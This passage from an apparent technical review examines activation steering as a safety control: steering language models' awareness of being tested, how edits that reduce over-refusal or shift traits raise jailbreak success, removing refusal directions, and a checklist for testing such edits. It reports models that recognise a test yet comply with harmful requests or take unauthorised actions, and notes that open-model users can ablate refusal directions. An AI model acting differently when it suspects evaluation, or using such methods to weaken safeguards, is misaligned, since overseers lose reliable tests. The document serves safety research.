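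Steering along the same direction had a clearer effect. Pushing activations towards the evaluation side raised the average score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the results were irregular and many outputs were empty. Heidari and colleagues steered one layer at a time, with vectors up to the length of an average activation. Anthropic used a tenth of that length, but across all layers. A very large vector may simply make the model write about evaluation, much as steering made Llama-3.3-70B write about body positions. That would not show that this direction normally affects whether the model mentions a test.

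Steering the other way did not consistently lower the score, which was already close to zero. The experiment therefore shows that steering can induce talk of being tested, but not that it can suppress such talk, which the safety application requires.

Different tools for reading activations also give different results. Anthropic looked for test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview with an activation verbalizer, which summarises an activation in words, and a difference-of-means probe. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Based on the verbalizer and the model's own words, 7.6% of audit turns showed test awareness, most of it unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns of internal coding work, the verbalizer found test awareness in only 0.3%.

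A developer can combine readouts the way an observer combines cues. If two readouts each wrongly flag 5% of transcripts and their errors are independent, they will both wrongly flag only 0.25%. Anthropic was accordingly more confident about the transcripts that both tools flagged. Weak agreement between tools can reflect independent errors, but it can also mean that one tool's output is mostly noise. Testing each tool on transcripts where the answer is known would show how much weight to give it.

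Even an accurate readout may not predict what the model will do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes activations decoded from transcripts, most of which monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some cases, the activations represented the scenario as a test and the model behaved well. In others, they represented it as a test of refusal and the model complied anyway, or it took an unauthorised action. Because the same representation accompanied both good and bad behaviour, suppressing it could make a test result look better or worse. The sample cannot show how common each pattern is.

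### Side effects are a different failure

Steering can be overridden, so that the target behaviour changes too little, or it can have side effects on other behaviours. Stronger steering may overcome an override but will usually make side effects worse. An experimenter who measures only the target behaviour will miss the side effects.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested for side effects when steering reduces over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. They applied five steering methods to models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each method, they checked whether the models stayed fluent, kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics, and still refused plainly harmful requests, both with and without a jailbreak (text designed to get round a model's safeguards)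 in the prompt.

All the methods reduced over-refusal and largely passed the first two checks, so someone who ran only the usual checks would have judged these edits safe. But the methods also substantially increased the success of jailbreaks, even when the researchers had built the steering to preserve refusal of harmful requests.

A constant shift in log-odds is enough to produce this pattern. In the invented example below, steering lowers the log-odds of refusal by 2 in both rows.

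| Harmful request | Refusal before steering | Refusal after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.8% (log-odds 6) | 98.2% (log-odds 4) |
| With a jailbreak | 73% (log-odds 1) | 27% (log-odds −1) |

The damage doesn't show on plain requests because the model refuses them by a wide margin. The jailbreak removes most of that margin, so the same shift changes the answer. Measuring log-odds on the plain requests would have revealed the problem before anyone tried a jailbreak.

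Goyal and Daumé also steered models to follow a passage in the prompt when it contradicts what the models learned in training. This worked, and the models could still answer from memory when there was no passage, but they became more susceptible to irrelevant passages. In one example, a passage names the winner of the 1996 college basketball championship, and the steered model gives that team as the winner for 1994. The steering seems to have made the models give more weight to any passage, relevant or not, whereas a perceptual observer would first judge whether the two cues have the same source.

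Edits with no apparent connection to safety can also weaken refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, and measured how often harmful requests drew an unsafe answer. Depending on the trait, steering raised this rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was typically below 15 points.

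The size of the effect depended on how closely the steering vector aligned with the model's refusal direction. In five of the six models, their cosine similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors in how steeply unsafe answers rose with the dose, on prompts with one type of jailbreak. In the smallest model it explained 2%. The additive view predicts such a relationship. If the log-odds of refusal equal w·h plus a constant, adding m·v changes them by

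m·(w·v) = m·|w|·|v|·cos(w, v)

so vectors that point away from w weaken refusal, and longer ones weaken it more.

Vector length may also explain part of why Li and colleagues found a steeper relationship in larger models. They interpret the trend as greater sensitivity to steering, but they added the vectors at their original lengths, and activations can be longer in larger models. The larger models may therefore have been steered with longer vectors, as in the Qwen3 models, where larger models at first appeared easier to steer.

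An obvious remedy is to remove the refusal direction from the steering vector before using it. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) compared this with removing a direction found by optimisation. They searched for a direction whose removal restores refusal of harmful requests without losing the intended effect of steering or increasing refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged across several kinds of jailbreak.

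| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Optimised direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the known refusal direction undid less than a fifth of the damage in two models and just under half in the third. This fits the evidence that refusal depends on several directions. But the optimised direction did much better, and that single direction was enough. In the Qwen models, it brought the rate of unsafe answers below the unsteered rate.

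Measured in percentage points, steering did the most damage to Qwen2.5-14B, but Llama-3.1-8B had the largest shift in log-odds. Its average rose by about 2.2, compared with 1.3 in Qwen2.5-14B and 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's very low starting rate made its shift look smaller in percentage points.

### Redundancy can protect a safeguard

The redundancy that weakens a developer's correction can also keep a safeguard working after damage at one point. For example, most of Gemma-2-9B's refusals remained after the ablation of any single category's direction. Redundancy worked against Li and Kasneci, who removed one known refusal direction and found that most of the harm remained in two of their models. Steering resistance could similarly help a model return to its task after either a malicious edit or a developer's correction.

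The protection from redundancy depends on how independent the copies are. Copies that inherit the same error fail together. Several refusal directions at one layer also offer little security against an attacker who can ablate all of them or edit a stage they all pass through. Anyone who can run an open model on their own hardware can edit every layer and position.

Safeguards are more independent when they are in different places. In Llama-2 7B, the default safety guidelines in the prompt still prevented most harmful answers after researchers ablated the refusal direction. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 describes classifiers outside the main model that can block a conversation or hand it to a less capable model. Steering the main model would not alter the classifiers' activations. But a less aligned model sometimes takes over, and Anthropic measured minor regressions as a result.

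### Whether steering survives further training

A developer can build an edit into a model's weights so that it applies every time the model runs. The experiment by Glass and colleagues showed that even when such an edit is almost intact after further training, the behaviour it suppressed can partly return. Checking that the edit is still in the weights therefore does not show that it still works.

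A developer may add a steering vector at run time to a model that has changed since the vector was computed. Heidari and colleagues compared successive training stages of two Olmo 3 models. The test-awareness direction changed noticeably between the base model and the first stage of instruction training, with cosine similarities of 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion one. It hardly changed after that, with a similarity of at least 0.998 between any two later stages.

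The effect of steering changed across training stages even though the direction stayed the same. In the smaller model, the peak effect grew through the later stages. In the larger model, it was strongest in the base model, fell after instruction training, and partly recovered in the final reasoning stage. The researchers recomputed the direction at each stage, so they did not test reusing an old vector. But an old vector that still points the right way could have a different effect on a retrained model.

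### Checks for a claim of control

These results suggest what a developer should test before relying on an edit as a safety control.

1. Put strong opposing evidence in the prompt. For test awareness, this means scenarios that range from realistic to obviously contrived. For refusal, it means jailbreaks as well as plain requests. An edit that works only on neutral prompts has not faced the conditions in which a control matters.

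2. Try several doses in both directions, and compare them with random vectors of the same length. If the behaviour changes in the same way whatever the direction, the edit is probably just disturbing the model. A range of doses also shows whether the effect levels off before the opposing evidence gives way.

3. Report log-odds as well as rates, which can hide a large shift when they are near 0% or 100%. For long answers, where no single token carries the decision, researchers can measure the log-odds of the first words of a refusal or fix the opening text and compare the next token.

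4. Edit one site, then many. The sites should include different token positions, layers and directions. If editing them together shifts the log-odds by more than the sum of the separate shifts, the single-site edit was leaving working copies behind. The total dose has to be comparable, or a stronger intervention will look like a more complete one.

5. Generate long outputs. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes returned to its task only after a paragraph of steered text. In one simulated conversation with Mythos 5.1, which covered many months, the decoded activations described a graded exercise long before the model's visible reasoning considered that the scenario might be a test. A short trial could miss either change.

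6. Use the largest model available, ideally the one that the developer will deploy. Goyal and Daumé tested nothing above 8 billion parameters, and Li and Kasneci nothing above 14 billion. Size had opposite effects in other experiments. Steering changed talk of testing less in Olmo3-32B than in the 7-billion-parameter version, whereas jailbreak success changed more in the larger Qwen models.

7. Read the target representation again after the edit, with a tool that played no part in choosing the vector. Without this step, a drop in what the model says about being tested could pass for a drop in what it represents. The tool also needs a measured false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations.

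8. Test neighbouring safety behaviours under the same opposing evidence, and repeat all the checks after any further training.
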